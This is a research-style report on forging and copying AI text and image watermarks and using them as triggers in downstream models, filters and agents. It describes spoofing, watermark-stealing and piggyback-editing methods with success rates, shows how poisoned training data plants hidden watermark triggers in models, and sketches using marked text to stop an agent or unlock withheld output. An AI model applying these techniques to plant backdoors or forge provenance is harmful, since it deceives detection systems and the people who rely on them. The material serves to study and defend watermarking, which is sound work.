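# Forged and copied AI watermarks as backdoor triggers in other systems

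## Watermarks, backdoors and the systems that react to them

An AI watermark is a hidden signal that a generative model leaves in its text, images or audio so that software can later recognise the output as machine-made. In the familiar case, people check for the watermark, as when a teacher tests an essay or a newsroom tests a photograph. Software can also act on the result without human involvement. If a chatbot, content filter or autonomous agent behaves differently when its input contains a watermark, anyone who can add the watermark can trigger that behaviour. An attacker might forge or copy the watermark to make an agent stop working or to make a model release something it would otherwise withhold.

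Researchers have forged watermarks and, separately, trained models to react to hidden signals. No published experiment or reported incident appears to combine these parts into a working attack on a deployed text watermark.

### Marks on content and marks on models

Two different techniques share the name "watermark". A *content watermark* is a hidden statistical or perceptual signal in a model's output that a detector can recognise. In text, the signal lies in the choice of words. Its pattern depends on a *watermark key*, a secret value that the detector also needs to test for the signal.

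An *ownership watermark* is a secret input-output behaviour that an owner trains into a model, or that a dataset induces in any model trained on it, so that the owner can later prove where the model came from. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related method, "data-driven" watermarking, in which the developer trains the model on particular trigger phrases and the mark shows only when someone prompts the model with one of them. An owner who suspects theft can type a trigger phrase into the suspect's product and check whether it gives the trained answer.

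Signed metadata is different from a content watermark, though the two are often confused because both indicate where content came from. The common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the page for a free checking tool, describes the company's version as a small, cryptographically signed note in a file's metadata, which any C2PA-aware software can read. Nobody without the signing key can write a valid note, but taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format removes it. A text watermark, by contrast, survives copying and pasting but gives only probabilistic evidence.

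A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called a *trigger*. "Trigger" can also mean a signal that sets off an openly written rule. By this definition, an ownership watermark is a backdoor with a legitimate purpose, and much of the literature that mentions watermarks and backdoors together is about ownership watermarks. A content watermark is not a backdoor, because it is part of a piece of text and does nothing until another system reacts to it. A *downstream system* is any model, filter or agent that receives content made elsewhere and acts on it, such as an email assistant, a moderation filter or a coding agent that reads web pages. In the attack this section covers, one company's model produces the watermark and somebody else's software reacts to it.

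### The green-list watermark

How hard a watermark is to forge, and how easily another system could pick it up, depends on what the signal consists of. The simplest text watermark to follow in detail is the green-list scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. At each position the model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. The watermark slips in between the scores and the draw:

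1. The model reads the text so far and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The software feeds the preceding token into a hash function, which turns it into a random-looking but repeatable number, and uses that number to seed a random number generator. In a keyed version the secret key goes into the hash as well.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
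4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

The lists change at the next position because the preceding token is different. "Grey" may be green after one word and red after another, so a reader sees no preference for or against it. The boost matters only where several tokens are about equally good. After "Barack", the score of "Obama" is so far ahead that a moderate δ changes nothing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues first described a harsher version of the scheme, which they then improved on. It banned red tokens outright, so it would sometimes have made "Obama" impossible after "Barack".

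Detection does not need the model. Anyone who holds the hash function, the generator and the key can rebuild the lists for each position and count. Let T be the number of tokens in the passage and G the number that are green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists lands on green with probability γ each time, and so should produce about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test measures how far the actual count lies above that expectation:

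z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens, about 150 words, has an expected green-token count of 100 when γ = 0.5, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 140 green tokens, z = 40 / 7.07 ≈ 5.66. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which gives a *false positive rate* (the share of unmarked content wrongly reported as watermarked) of about 3 in 100,000. On the same normal approximation, an unmarked passage reaches 5.66 less than once in a hundred million times. The average count was higher, at 159.5, when the team generated some 500 passages of this length with δ = 2, using the small open model OPT-1.3B. The detector caught 98.4% of them. Those it missed were mainly passages where the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing memorised text.

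The formula helps an attacker because it uses only G, T and γ, so the test does not depend on who chose the tokens. With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, the threshold is 129 green tokens, 29 more than expected by chance. Any process that reaches that number passes, so a forger can get up to 71 tokens wrong.

The formula also shows that a system tied to the detector would sometimes react when nobody is attacking it. At a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, a filter that screened a million unmarked passages a day would react to about 30 of them. Repetitive text can be more prone to false positives. The lists are fixed for a given preceding token, so a human author who keeps repeating a pair of words that happens to be green adds a green token each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated sequence only once.

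SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind scheme that Dathathri and colleagues introduced, also uses a secret preference that depends on context, but applies it through a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. In their experiments, the seed comes from the key and the last four tokens. It defines a series of functions, g₁ to gₘ, each of which assigns every token a 0 or a 1. With three functions, the software draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, repeats allowed. It pairs them and keeps the one with the higher g₁ value in each pair, then pairs the winners under g₂ and settles the final under g₃, breaking ties at random. The winner becomes the next token. The experiments mostly used 30 rounds. The green list tilts the model's probabilities, but a tournament with two competitors per match leaves them unchanged on average over the random seeds, so Dathathri and colleagues call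 this configuration non-distortionary. The detector recomputes the g values and averages them over all tokens and rounds. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. As Desyatirikov (2026) points out in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, with fixed keys a given context always favours the same candidates. As with the green list, this gives an outsider who wants to forge the watermark a stable pattern to try to learn.

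Both schemes produce weaker watermarks when the model has little choice about which words to use. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the open-source SynthID-Text code on two freely downloadable models and found that detection was near chance on computer code. A few paragraphs of prose will therefore carry a watermark into another system better than a code snippet will.

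### From a mark to a change of behaviour

The attack needs four things to happen in order.

1. The attacker obtains the mark. *Spoofing*, or forging, means making content that the detector accepts as watermarked although the key holder's model did not produce it. *Replay*, or copying, means reusing genuinely watermarked content, unchanged, in a place its producer did not intend. *Piggyback spoofing* lies in between: the attacker edits a few words of genuine text so that the meaning changes while the watermark survives.
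2. The attacker puts the marked content into something the downstream system reads, such as an email, a web page or an uploaded document.
3. The downstream system recognises the mark.
4. Its behaviour changes in a way the attacker wants.

Obtaining a watermark is often easy, since anyone with an account can ask a watermarked model for text and copy the answer. The attacker can also largely control what the text means. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word of it. An attacker can therefore write a message in one language, have Claude translate it, and get a genuine watermark on their own message. Attackers need forgery when the model would refuse to write the text or when the wording has to be exact. Having the model proofread the text does not solve the second problem, because only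 its few corrections can carry the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list "stealing" and spoofing among the known weaknesses of this type of watermark, and neither requires access to the key holder's internal systems.

Getting watermarked text to a target system is not very difficult either. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that the watermark stays in text when it is copied and pasted and may persist through some editing. An agent that reads incoming mail or searches the web routinely takes in text from strangers.

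Most of the argument depends on how a downstream system recognizes a watermark, which can happen in two very different ways. In the first, a developer writes a rule that runs a detector on incoming text and takes some action if the score exceeds a threshold. Such rules can have innocent purposes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues noted in 2023 that people who assemble training data need to find synthetic text and leave it out. A pipeline that drops watermarked documents follows such a rule, and anyone who could forge the watermark onto a human-written document could get that document dropped. The rule is as reliable as the detector, anyone with access to the code can read it, and the developer can easily delete it. Strictly speaking, this is not a backdoor, because nothing is hidden in the model.

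In the second case, the downstream model has learned during training to respond differently to text with the watermark's statistical pattern, and no detector is involved. The association is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker might plant it through poisoned training data, or it might arise without anyone intending it. The natural measure here is the *attack success rate*, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the attacker's intended behaviour. This kind of backdoor is much harder to achieve, because the model does not have the key. It would have to learn, from the text alone, a preference that a keyed hash scatters over the whole vocabulary and changes with every context, rather than the rare word or fixed phrase that most people imagine as a backdoor trigger. If the model did learn the pattern, though, the developer could not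 find it by reading the code and would have nothing obvious to delete.

The two routes also set different standards for a forgery. Forged text can trigger a written rule only if it passes the key holder's test at the key holder's threshold. To trigger a learned association, it only has to resemble whatever the downstream model learned from, which could be a crude version of the mark that the official detector would reject. Text that easily passes the official test might therefore fail to trigger the model's learned behavior.

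A deployed model can stop responding when it receives a particular input. Anthropic publishes a fixed test string that makes Claude refuse, so that developers can check how their software handles refusals. But the string is an exact, visible sequence of characters, so this example doesn't show whether a statistical watermark could have the same effect.

### Where the marks are now, and who can read them

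For several years, downstream systems would rarely have encountered a text watermark other than Google's SynthID-Text. Dathathri and colleagues tested it on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, found no significant difference in users' ratings, and reported in 2024 that the Gemini chatbot was using it. The larger change came in the summer of 2026 with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative systems to make their output machine-readable and detectable as synthetic. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, stress how much the Act qualifies that duty, because how robust the mark has to be depends on technical feasibility, cost, the limits of each type of content and the state of the art.

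The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. By then, according to Nemecek and colleagues, about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed a Code of Practice that accepts watermarking as one way to comply and commits signatories to provide detection. The Code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* A separate, narrower duty applies to those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on certain matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that this second duty no longer applies once a person with legal responsibility for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text. The hidden mark can stay in the text whether or not the second duty applies.

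Anthropic announced its text watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, in August 2026. It applies worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it by region, and users cannot switch it off. The law allows a transition period for systems launched before 2 August, and Anthropic spent the autumn adding the watermark to older models. Desyatirikov records that the company's table listed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as unmarked on 23 September and as marked by 8 November. By early December the table listed a text watermark for every model, back to Claude Opus 3, with a warning that six of the older ones may not carry it reliably under unusual sampling settings. OpenAI has also promised provenance signals for text, according to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026).

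The mark will therefore appear in much ordinary writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) describes a communications team that drafts a press release by hand, has Claude tidy or translate it, and gets back a document with an AI signature. A rule that halts an agent on marked text would halt it on harmless press releases like this one, and giving marked text special trust would extend that trust to anyone with a Claude account.

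Few organisations could write such a rule today, because few can run the detector. In early December 2026 Anthropic's detection service was in private preview. Anthropic says the eligible groups are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups, and selected enterprises that need to check their own Claude output to meet their obligations. Others can only register interest. Stellman (2026) makes the same point about ordinary users in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. By contrast, anyone can use the public tool for C2PA notes in files.

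Desyatirikov's audit shows roughly how far an outsider can get in detecting a watermark without the key. It repeatedly has the model write out a number and then pick one of four fruits, and checks whether the digits just before the choice sway it in the same direction across different sentence openings. Ten initial set-ups on Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says is marked, found nothing. A redesigned version found a large effect: the average share of the favoured fruit varied by 0.57 from one number to another, against 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that were then unmarked. When Anthropic later listed one of those two, Sonnet 5, as marked, its figure rose from 0.12 to 0.47. These results look very much like a watermark, but Desyatirikov reports the planned test on Fable as inconclusive because the model refused some numbers more often than others, which broke a condition of the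 plan. A later check also found that an open model with no watermark produced an equally large effect under the same probe, so the size of the effect cannot by itself prove a watermark. Even a clean result would have been evidence about the model as a whole, not about whether a given email carries the mark.

Because access to the detector is restricted, few systems have both a detector and a rule that reacts to it, and a forger cannot check a forgery before using it. Someone who copies genuine output does not need to check. Anthropic plans to widen access over time, and every organisation that gains a detector can attach a rule to it. The company's documentation warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" and shows only that Claude may have processed the content at some point. A downstream system that treated the mark as proof of who was speaking, or of permission to do something,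 would be relying on a claim that Anthropic does not make.

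## How a watermark is forged or copied

The easiest way to present a watermark to another system is replay, which means copying genuine watermarked output. The attacker needs only one query, and no detector or knowledge of the scheme. Because the watermark is genuine, the official detector recognizes it about as often as in any other output of the same length. The copied text should also match any pattern that a downstream model learned from such output in training.

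An attacker has to forge a watermark when the model refuses to write the text. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) found that a Llama model with 13 billion parameters refused 100% of their strongly harmful requests, so there was no watermarked answer to copy.

Forging also matters when the attacker needs a watermark on their own text. A finished message has a fixed number of green tokens under a given key, so a forger can't add a watermark without changing the words or adding more. They can reword the message until it passes while keeping its meaning, or keep the exact words and surround them with marked text. A forger can add a watermark to a finished image more easily, because small changes to the pixels can carry one without a viewer noticing.

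### Editing genuine text

Designers want a watermark to survive light editing, so that a student cannot remove it by changing a few words. Piggyback spoofing exploits this robustness. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who queries the watermarked model once and then edits the answer. In one of their examples, a watermarked passage about Alan Turing had a detection score of z = 5.98. The score was still 5.98 after they changed his birth year from 1912 to 1950, his nationality to American and his work on chemistry to musicology.

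Such an attacker can replace any five tokens in the 200-token passage from the previous section and still keep its z-score above the threshold of 4. The passage has 140 green tokens and z ≈ 5.66. Each replacement can reduce the green count by at most two, because the new token may be red and the token after it may turn red too, since each token determines the lists for the next position. Five replacements therefore leave at least 130 green tokens, which gives z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.24. A sixth could bring the count down to 128 and z to 3.96.

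That is the worst case. A replacement chosen without knowledge of the lists is green half the time, and so is the token after it. Since 70% of the original tokens were green, each replacement removes only 0.4 green tokens on average, and an attacker could scatter more than 25 of them through the passage before the expected score fell below 4. Inserting a continuous block lowers the score even less. A 30-token sentence written by the attacker affects only the one original token that follows it, and the expected score of the longer passage is about 5.2. This matters for the attack in this report because a single sentence can hold an instruction to an agent.

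SynthID-Text tolerates fewer scattered edits. Its seed depends on the last four tokens, so a single edit can disturb five positions instead of two. Most of the damage from an inserted block is again at its edge.

Pang and colleagues tested two kinds of editing. In the first, they inserted words from a list of 200 toxic tokens at random positions and measured how many they could add before detection failed. They tested the green-list scheme and two others, Unigram, which uses the same green list at every position, and Exp, which alters the random draw instead of the scores. For all three, the median number of insertions was above 20% of the original length, or more than 40 in a 200-token text. This is similar to the result of the arithmetic above, where 40 scattered insertions would leave the example passage with an expected z of about 4.1. OpenAI's moderation model rated the edited texts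 as policy violations with a median confidence above 0.8, up from about 0.01 before the edits.

The second test is closer to what an attacker would want, because inserting random toxic words produces obvious nonsense. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each sentence to make it false or reverse its meaning. Of the edited green-list texts, 94.17% stayed above z = 4. The team read a random sample of 100 and judged 92% of them fluent and contrary to the original.

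The better a watermark survives honest editing, the more an attacker can add to the text without destroying the watermark. *DualGuard* (2025), which proposes a defence, explains that a piggybacked text is hard to detect because it keeps the original signal and looks almost the same as a harmless paraphrase. The detector can show that most of the words came from a watermarked model, but not that any particular sentence did. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) treats the attack as an open weakness of existing schemes, two years after Pang and colleagues described it.

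An attacker who can query the detector can also forge a watermark without working out its rules. Pang and colleagues describe a forger who writes with a small local model, submits the text to a public detection service as it grows, and uses the returned score to decide which words to keep. The number of queries rises in proportion to the length of the text. A service that returned only a yes or no would still help a forger choose among several attempts.

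### Learning the rules from samples

An attacker needs a working model of the watermark to write marked text from scratch. In the *MarkSec* (2026) taxonomy of attacks, spoofing usually follows from "stealing", which means recovering enough of the hidden rules to satisfy the detector. Stealing is possible because a fixed key keeps the pattern stable, so enough samples will reveal it.

Jovanović and colleagues automated this in 2024. They assume an attacker who knows the scheme and its settings but not the key, and who sees only the text that the watermarked model returns. The method compares how often a token follows a given context in the marked text with how often it does so in ordinary text. If a word follows a certain phrase 6% of the time in the marked samples and 3% of the time in ordinary writing, the ratio of 2 suggests that the word is green in that context. The attacker then runs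 their own model, which need not be watermarked or safe, and raises the scores of the tokens that look green.

The main target was KGW2-SelfHash, a later version of the green-list scheme that uses the three preceding tokens and the candidate token itself. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, most three-token contexts appear too rarely to give a reliable ratio. Jovanović and colleagues therefore also counted what follows parts of the context, since a single token often determines the lists in this scheme. Without these additional counts, the success rate in one test fell from around 80% to below 50%.

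The full attack used 30,000 queries, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices, but the results levelled off at about 10,000 queries. A forgery counted as a success if the detector accepted it at a false positive rate of 0.1% and GPT-4 also rated it as good writing. The success rate averaged just over 80% with a Mistral model as the attacker, on texts of about 450 tokens. Results for other green-list variants were mostly similar. The hardest to forge was KGW2-Sum, whose forgeries passed 54% to 77% of the time. It mixes all three preceding tokens into the seed, so an attacker can learn less from partial contexts.

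The forgeries passed just as often when the text answered harmful requests, even though the attacker had learned the pattern only from harmless samples. The Mistral model refused only 4% of those requests. The attacker could also paraphrase an existing text into marked form, which worked at least 74% of the time in several tests. But these were research models, and in 2024 Jovanović and colleagues knew of no deployed text watermark that anyone could attack this way.

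Another approach is to estimate the secret itself. *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models* (Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues, 2025) attacks a scheme that uses a secret list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each position in the text. Like the non-distortionary setting of SynthID-Text, this "distortion-free" scheme leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged on average, so simply counting favoured words reveals less.

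Their version splits the vocabulary into two halves and reduces each token to a 0 or a 1, depending on its half. The output is 1 if the secret number is greater than the probability the model gave to one particular half, and 0 otherwise. Each sample narrows the range for the secret number. If the probability was 0.3 and the output was 1, the number is above 0.3. If another sample had a probability of 0.6 at the same position and the output was 0, the number is at most 0.6. The attacker takes the midpoint, 0.45, and the estimate improves with more samples. An optimisation program does this for all positions at once, even when some samples start at an unknown point in the list or are corrupted.

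On OPT-125M, a very small language model, text made with either the estimated key or the real one became detectable after about 20 binary tokens. With 5% of the samples corrupted, detection took more than 45 tokens. This is far from a practical attack. The test allowed a 5% false positive rate (p < 0.05), and the output was a string of zeros and ones rather than readable text. The method also uses the model's probabilities, which someone who sees only finished text does not have. SynthID-Text has no such list of numbers tied to positions, so the result does not apply to it directly.

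### Forging without knowing the scheme

Newer attacks don't require the attacker to know how the watermark works. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) relies on watermark radioactivity, which means that a model trained on watermarked text tends to reproduce some of the watermark in its own output. The attacker collects 10,000 samples from the watermarked model, fine-tunes (further trains) an open model on them, and compares the scores that the open model gives to each token before and after fine-tuning. Averaging the differences over many contexts should largely cancel out those due to subject matter, leaving a consistent tilt towards the watermark. The attacker then amplifies this tilt and adds it to the original open model's scores, which makes that model write watermarked text.

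In tests on research models, the green-list scheme's detector accepted between 51% and 97% of the forgeries at a nominal false positive rate of 0.1%, depending on the models and the writing task. In three of the four tests, it accepted forgeries more often than genuine watermarked text. At a nominal rate of 1%, it accepted 70% to 99% of the forgeries. The attack was weaker when the victim and attacker models came from different families. With GPT-OSS 20B and Phi-4 as victims and small Llama models as attackers, 35% to 42% of the forgeries passed at the 0.1% setting.

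DITTO is the most relevant of these experiments to current products because it also targeted SynthID-Text. On creative writing, the detector accepted 80% to 87% of the forgeries at the nominal 0.1% setting. On book reports, the attack almost entirely failed. The detector accepted 8% of the forgeries from one attacking model and 1% from the other, compared with 2% and 3% of ordinary text from the same two models. These results contradict An and colleagues' conclusion that the method has a "universal ability" to imitate watermarks.

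There are other reasons to treat the figures with care. The detector flagged between 1% and 10% of the ordinary text from the attacking models, although its nominal false positive rate was 0.1%. Two tables give different success rates, 85% and 64%, for what appears to be the same green-list test on creative writing. An and colleagues also re-ran the attack by Jovanović and colleagues on their own models, and only 4% to 28% of its forgeries passed at the 0.1% setting, compared with the 80% originally reported. A rival attack called De-Mark, which tries to recover the green-list rules, did about as well as DITTO, with each ahead in two of the four tests. A success rate from one of these papers is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on another model, task or watermark.

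*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of samples needed to 100 pairs, each made up of an ordinary text and the watermarked model's paraphrase of it. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to paraphrase. The model generates rewrites and receives a numerical reward for each. A reference model estimates each word's probability twice, once given the original text and once given the watermarked paraphrase. Words that are more likely given the paraphrase earn a higher reward. The reward shrinks where one continuation is far more likely than all others, as with "Obama" after "Barack", because a change there would probably damage the meaning. Another part of the reward measures whether the whole rewrite preserves the original's meaning.

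Huang and colleagues tested five attacking models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, against six watermarking schemes, which did not include SynthID-Text. Training took between 45 and 90 minutes on four professional graphics cards. An attack counted as successful if the detector accepted the text and an automatic test found that its meaning was preserved. Success rates ranged from 29% to 62%. These figures are hard to compare with those of Jovanović and colleagues because Huang and colleagues don't state a false positive rate for their main results.

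RLSpoofer's clearest advantage was against PF-Watermark, a distortion-free scheme. Its best model succeeded 62% of the time after training on 100 pairs, while ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs succeeded less than 9% of the time. But the result looks fragile, because doubling RLSpoofer's training pairs to 200 cut its success rate to about 25%. RLSpoofer had no clear lead on the basic green-list scheme, where fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs did slightly better with two of the five models. Its main gain was that it needed far less training data.

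When Huang and colleagues ran DITTO on one green-list variant, the detector accepted 94% of its output, but only 56% also kept the meaning of the source text. The higher rate applies if an attacker only wants to set off a system that reacts to the watermark, and the lower rate applies if the text must also deliver a particular message.

A moderate success rate is less of a problem for triggering a backdoor than for most uses of forgery, because a single accepted text can set off the trigger. Someone trying to discredit a company with thousands of fake texts needs most of them to pass. Even at RLSpoofer's lowest success rate of 29%, ten independent attempts would give about a 97% chance of at least one success. Real attempts may not be independent, because a text that is hard to mark may fail each time. A series of odd messages could also attract attention.

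### Marking images

An attacker can forge a watermark on an existing image as well as on a new one. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed both for semantic watermarks, starting from a single watermarked image. A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A semantic watermark puts a pattern in the starting noise, which affects the arrangement and details of the finished picture. To check for the watermark, the owner runs the steps in reverse to recover roughly the original noise, then looks for the pattern.

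The security of these schemes depended on the idea that outsiders could not reverse the process without the owner's model. Müller and colleagues, who work at Ruhr University Bochum, found that a freely available model could do it well enough, even when it had a different architecture from the target and separate training. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 for two attacks:

- *Imprinting* marks an existing picture, such as a real photograph. The attacker recovers the noise from the marked reference image, then adjusts the photograph slightly until reversing it gives similar noise.
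- *Reprompting* makes a new picture. The attacker takes the recovered noise and generates an image from it with a prompt of their own.

Imprinting can make a real photograph look machine-made. Reprompting produces a machine-made picture whose watermark misidentifies the service or user that made it. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes reprompting as effectively a replay of the watermark signal, because the attacker reuses the mark while changing everything the viewer sees.

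Müller and colleagues tested both attacks against two schemes on four target models. The first scheme, Gaussian Shading, can identify the user who requested an image. With its detector set to a false positive rate of one in a million, imprinting succeeded for 95% to 100% of images and a single attempt at reprompting for 66% to 99.5%. Every accepted forgery identified the user whose image the attacker had copied. They tested the second scheme, Tree-Ring, at a false positive rate of 1%. On three of the models, imprinting succeeded for 84% to 100% of images and reprompting for 88% to 97%. On the fourth, FLUX.1, the rates were only 23% and 13%, probably because its components differ most from those of the attacker's model. With several attempts per image, the success rate of reprompting on FLUX.1 rose to 35%.

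Imprinting alters the picture. Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerability in AI image recognition* shows a photograph of a dog and a cat with slightly shifted edges and a little blurring. The distortion is worst in text and faces, so the team developed a way to leave those areas untouched. Stricter detection thresholds did not help the defender, because ordinary compression and noise weaken a genuine watermark enough that its score overlaps with those of forgeries. *SemBind* (2026) later used the same attacks to test a defence, and extended imprinting to two newer semantic schemes, PRC and Gaussian-Shading++.

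In *WMCopier*, Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) attacked a commercial watermarking system. Semantic watermarks had not been deployed at the time. They trained an image generator on 5,000 marked pictures so that it learned to reproduce the watermark. They then added a limited amount of noise to an unmarked picture and used the generator to remove it, which left the watermark in the result. The attacker needs no information about the scheme and no access to the detector, but the watermark must stay the same while the attacker collects the samples.

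Dong and colleagues tested their forgery method, WMCopier, on Amazon's Titan image generator. Amazon's detection service accepted 99% to 100% of the forgeries across four sets of pictures, including real photographs, and usually gave them its highest confidence rating. An earlier method, which averages the difference between marked and unmarked images, succeeded 28% to 42% of the time. On four open-source schemes, WMCopier succeeded 86% to 100% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. The forged watermarks were usually somewhat weaker than genuine ones after compression or blurring, so a system that receives heavily processed images might miss more of them. The team reported the attack to Amazon and worked with the company on possible defences.

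### Which deployed watermarks have been tested

The success rates below come from different models, tasks and detector settings, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method | Experiments by | What the attacker needs | Reported effort | Success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None needed | Access to the watermarked model | One query | Same as genuine output | Same as the detector's |
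| Piggyback spoofing | Pang and colleagues | One marked text | One query and a few edits | 94% | About 0.003% (z = 4) |
| Watermark stealing | Jovanović and colleagues | Marked text and knowledge of the scheme | 30,000 queries, $42 | About 80% on the main target | 0.1% |
| Key estimation | Reynolds and colleagues | Marked binary strings and the model's probabilities | 100 prompts | Close to the real key, on binary text only | 5% |
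| DITTO | An and colleagues | Marked text | 10,000 samples and fine-tuning | Green list 51–97%; SynthID-Text 80–87% on creative writing, 1–8% on book reports | Nominally 0.1% |
| RLSpoofer | Huang and colleagues | 100 pairs of ordinary and marked text | 45–90 minutes on four graphics cards | 29–62%, with meaning preserved | Not stated with the main results |
| Imprinting an image | Müller and colleagues | One marked image and an open model | Up to 150 adjustment steps | Gaussian Shading 95–100%; Tree-Ring 23–100% | 0.0001%; 1% |
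| Reprompting an image | Müller and colleagues | One marked image and an open model | One new image | Gaussian Shading 66–99.5%; Tree-Ring 13–97% | 0.0001%; 1% |
| WMCopier | Dong and colleagues | Marked images | 5,000 images and training a generator | 99–100% on Amazon Titan | Amazon's own setting |

Amazon's image watermark is the only deployed one in these experiments, and it failed almost completely. Dong and colleagues could test it because Amazon offered a detection service they could query. They listed Google's SynthID image watermark as deployed too, but its detector was not public. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has put that watermark on more than ten billion images and video frames, and that only trusted testers can check for it. Outsiders therefore don't know how well it resists an attack like WMCopier.

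None of the text experiments targeted Gemini or Claude. An and colleagues tested the SynthID-Text method on Llama models they had watermarked themselves, with mixed results. Nobody has shown that the same attack would work with Google's or Anthropic's keys, on much larger models and against their production detectors. Replay doesn't depend on any of this, since it uses real output. Piggyback spoofing should also work to some extent on any watermark that survives editing, as Anthropic says Claude's may. However, only those with access to Claude's detector can measure how much an attacker could add to Claude's text before the detector rejected it.

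## Training a model to react to a watermark

A model can learn during training to react to a watermark without running a detector, either by accident or because an attacker poisoned the training data. Researchers have trained image and speech models to react to watermarks, often with success rates above 90%. No published experiment appears to have done this with a keyed text watermark, so the evidence for text is indirect.

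### How poisoned examples create a trigger

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on 100,000 labelled photographs, many from outside sources. An attacker adds an invisible watermark to 10,000 of them and changes their labels to "tractor". The training set now contains marked terriers, teapots and bridges labelled as tractors, alongside many more unmarked ones with correct labels. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors on both groups. Only the watermark distinguishes the two groups, so the model can fit both only by responding to it or by memorising individual pictures.

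Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, write the goal of such training as a weighted sum of two errors. In simplified notation, training looks for the weights that minimise

(1 − α) · L_clean + α · L_marked

L_clean is the average error on unmarked examples, measured against the correct answers. L_marked is the average error on marked examples, measured against the attacker's chosen answer. An attacker who runs the training can set α directly. Someone who only contributes data can't, but ordinary training minimizes the average error over the whole dataset, which equals this sum when α is the *poisoning rate*, the share of training examples that the attacker has marked. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the clean examples outweigh the marked ones by 99 to 1. The attack can still work because, if the model can detect the watermark,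 reducing one error barely increases the other.

A backdoor has to leave the model's normal behaviour intact, so researchers report *clean accuracy*, the share of unmarked test inputs that the model handles correctly, alongside the attack success rate. If the attacker's target label were "tractor", a classifier that gave every picture that label would have a perfect attack success rate but low clean accuracy. Some studies also report how often unmarked inputs produce the attacker's result, called the misfire rate here to distinguish it from a detector's false positive rate.

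### Why a watermark makes a good trigger

Early image backdoors used visible triggers, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) hid the trigger in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where people can't see it. The idea of making triggers with a watermarking network goes back to *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020; published 2021).

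They used the design of StegaStamp, a system for hiding links in photographs. Its encoder adds faint noise to a picture to carry a short string of text, and a decoder learns to read the string back. The string stays the same, but the noise differs from picture to picture because the encoder fits it to the content. The attacker needs only the encoder. The victim's model learns the signal from the poisoned examples, without the decoder.

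When Li, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training pictures, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of marked photographs of objects and 100% of marked faces. Accuracy on unmarked pictures was 85.5% for objects and 96.5% for faces, compared with 85.8% and 97.3% for models trained on clean data. The attack's success rate stayed above 95% when they poisoned only 2%.

They also tested whether an attacker could reuse a trigger. When they added the noise made for one photograph of an object to another, the success rate fell to 23.3%, but with faces it stayed at 98.1%, perhaps because faces resemble one another. An attacker who has the encoder doesn't need to reuse noise. Marked pictures from an unrelated collection triggered the backdoor almost every time, and so did marked squares of random noise. The classifiers had learned to recognise something that the encoder's marks have in common, regardless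 of what the picture shows. *GhostEncoder* (2023) later applied a similar trigger to image models that learn from unlabelled pictures.

The qualities that people want in a watermark also help a backdoor trigger. *Mark My Words* (2023), a study of text watermarks, lists accurate detection, unchanged quality and resistance to editing among the requirements. Someone looking through the training data is unlikely to notice a mark that leaves the quality of a picture or recording unchanged. Resistance to editing helps because the victim may resize or compress the data before training, and a website may do the same to the attacker's file before it reaches the finished model.

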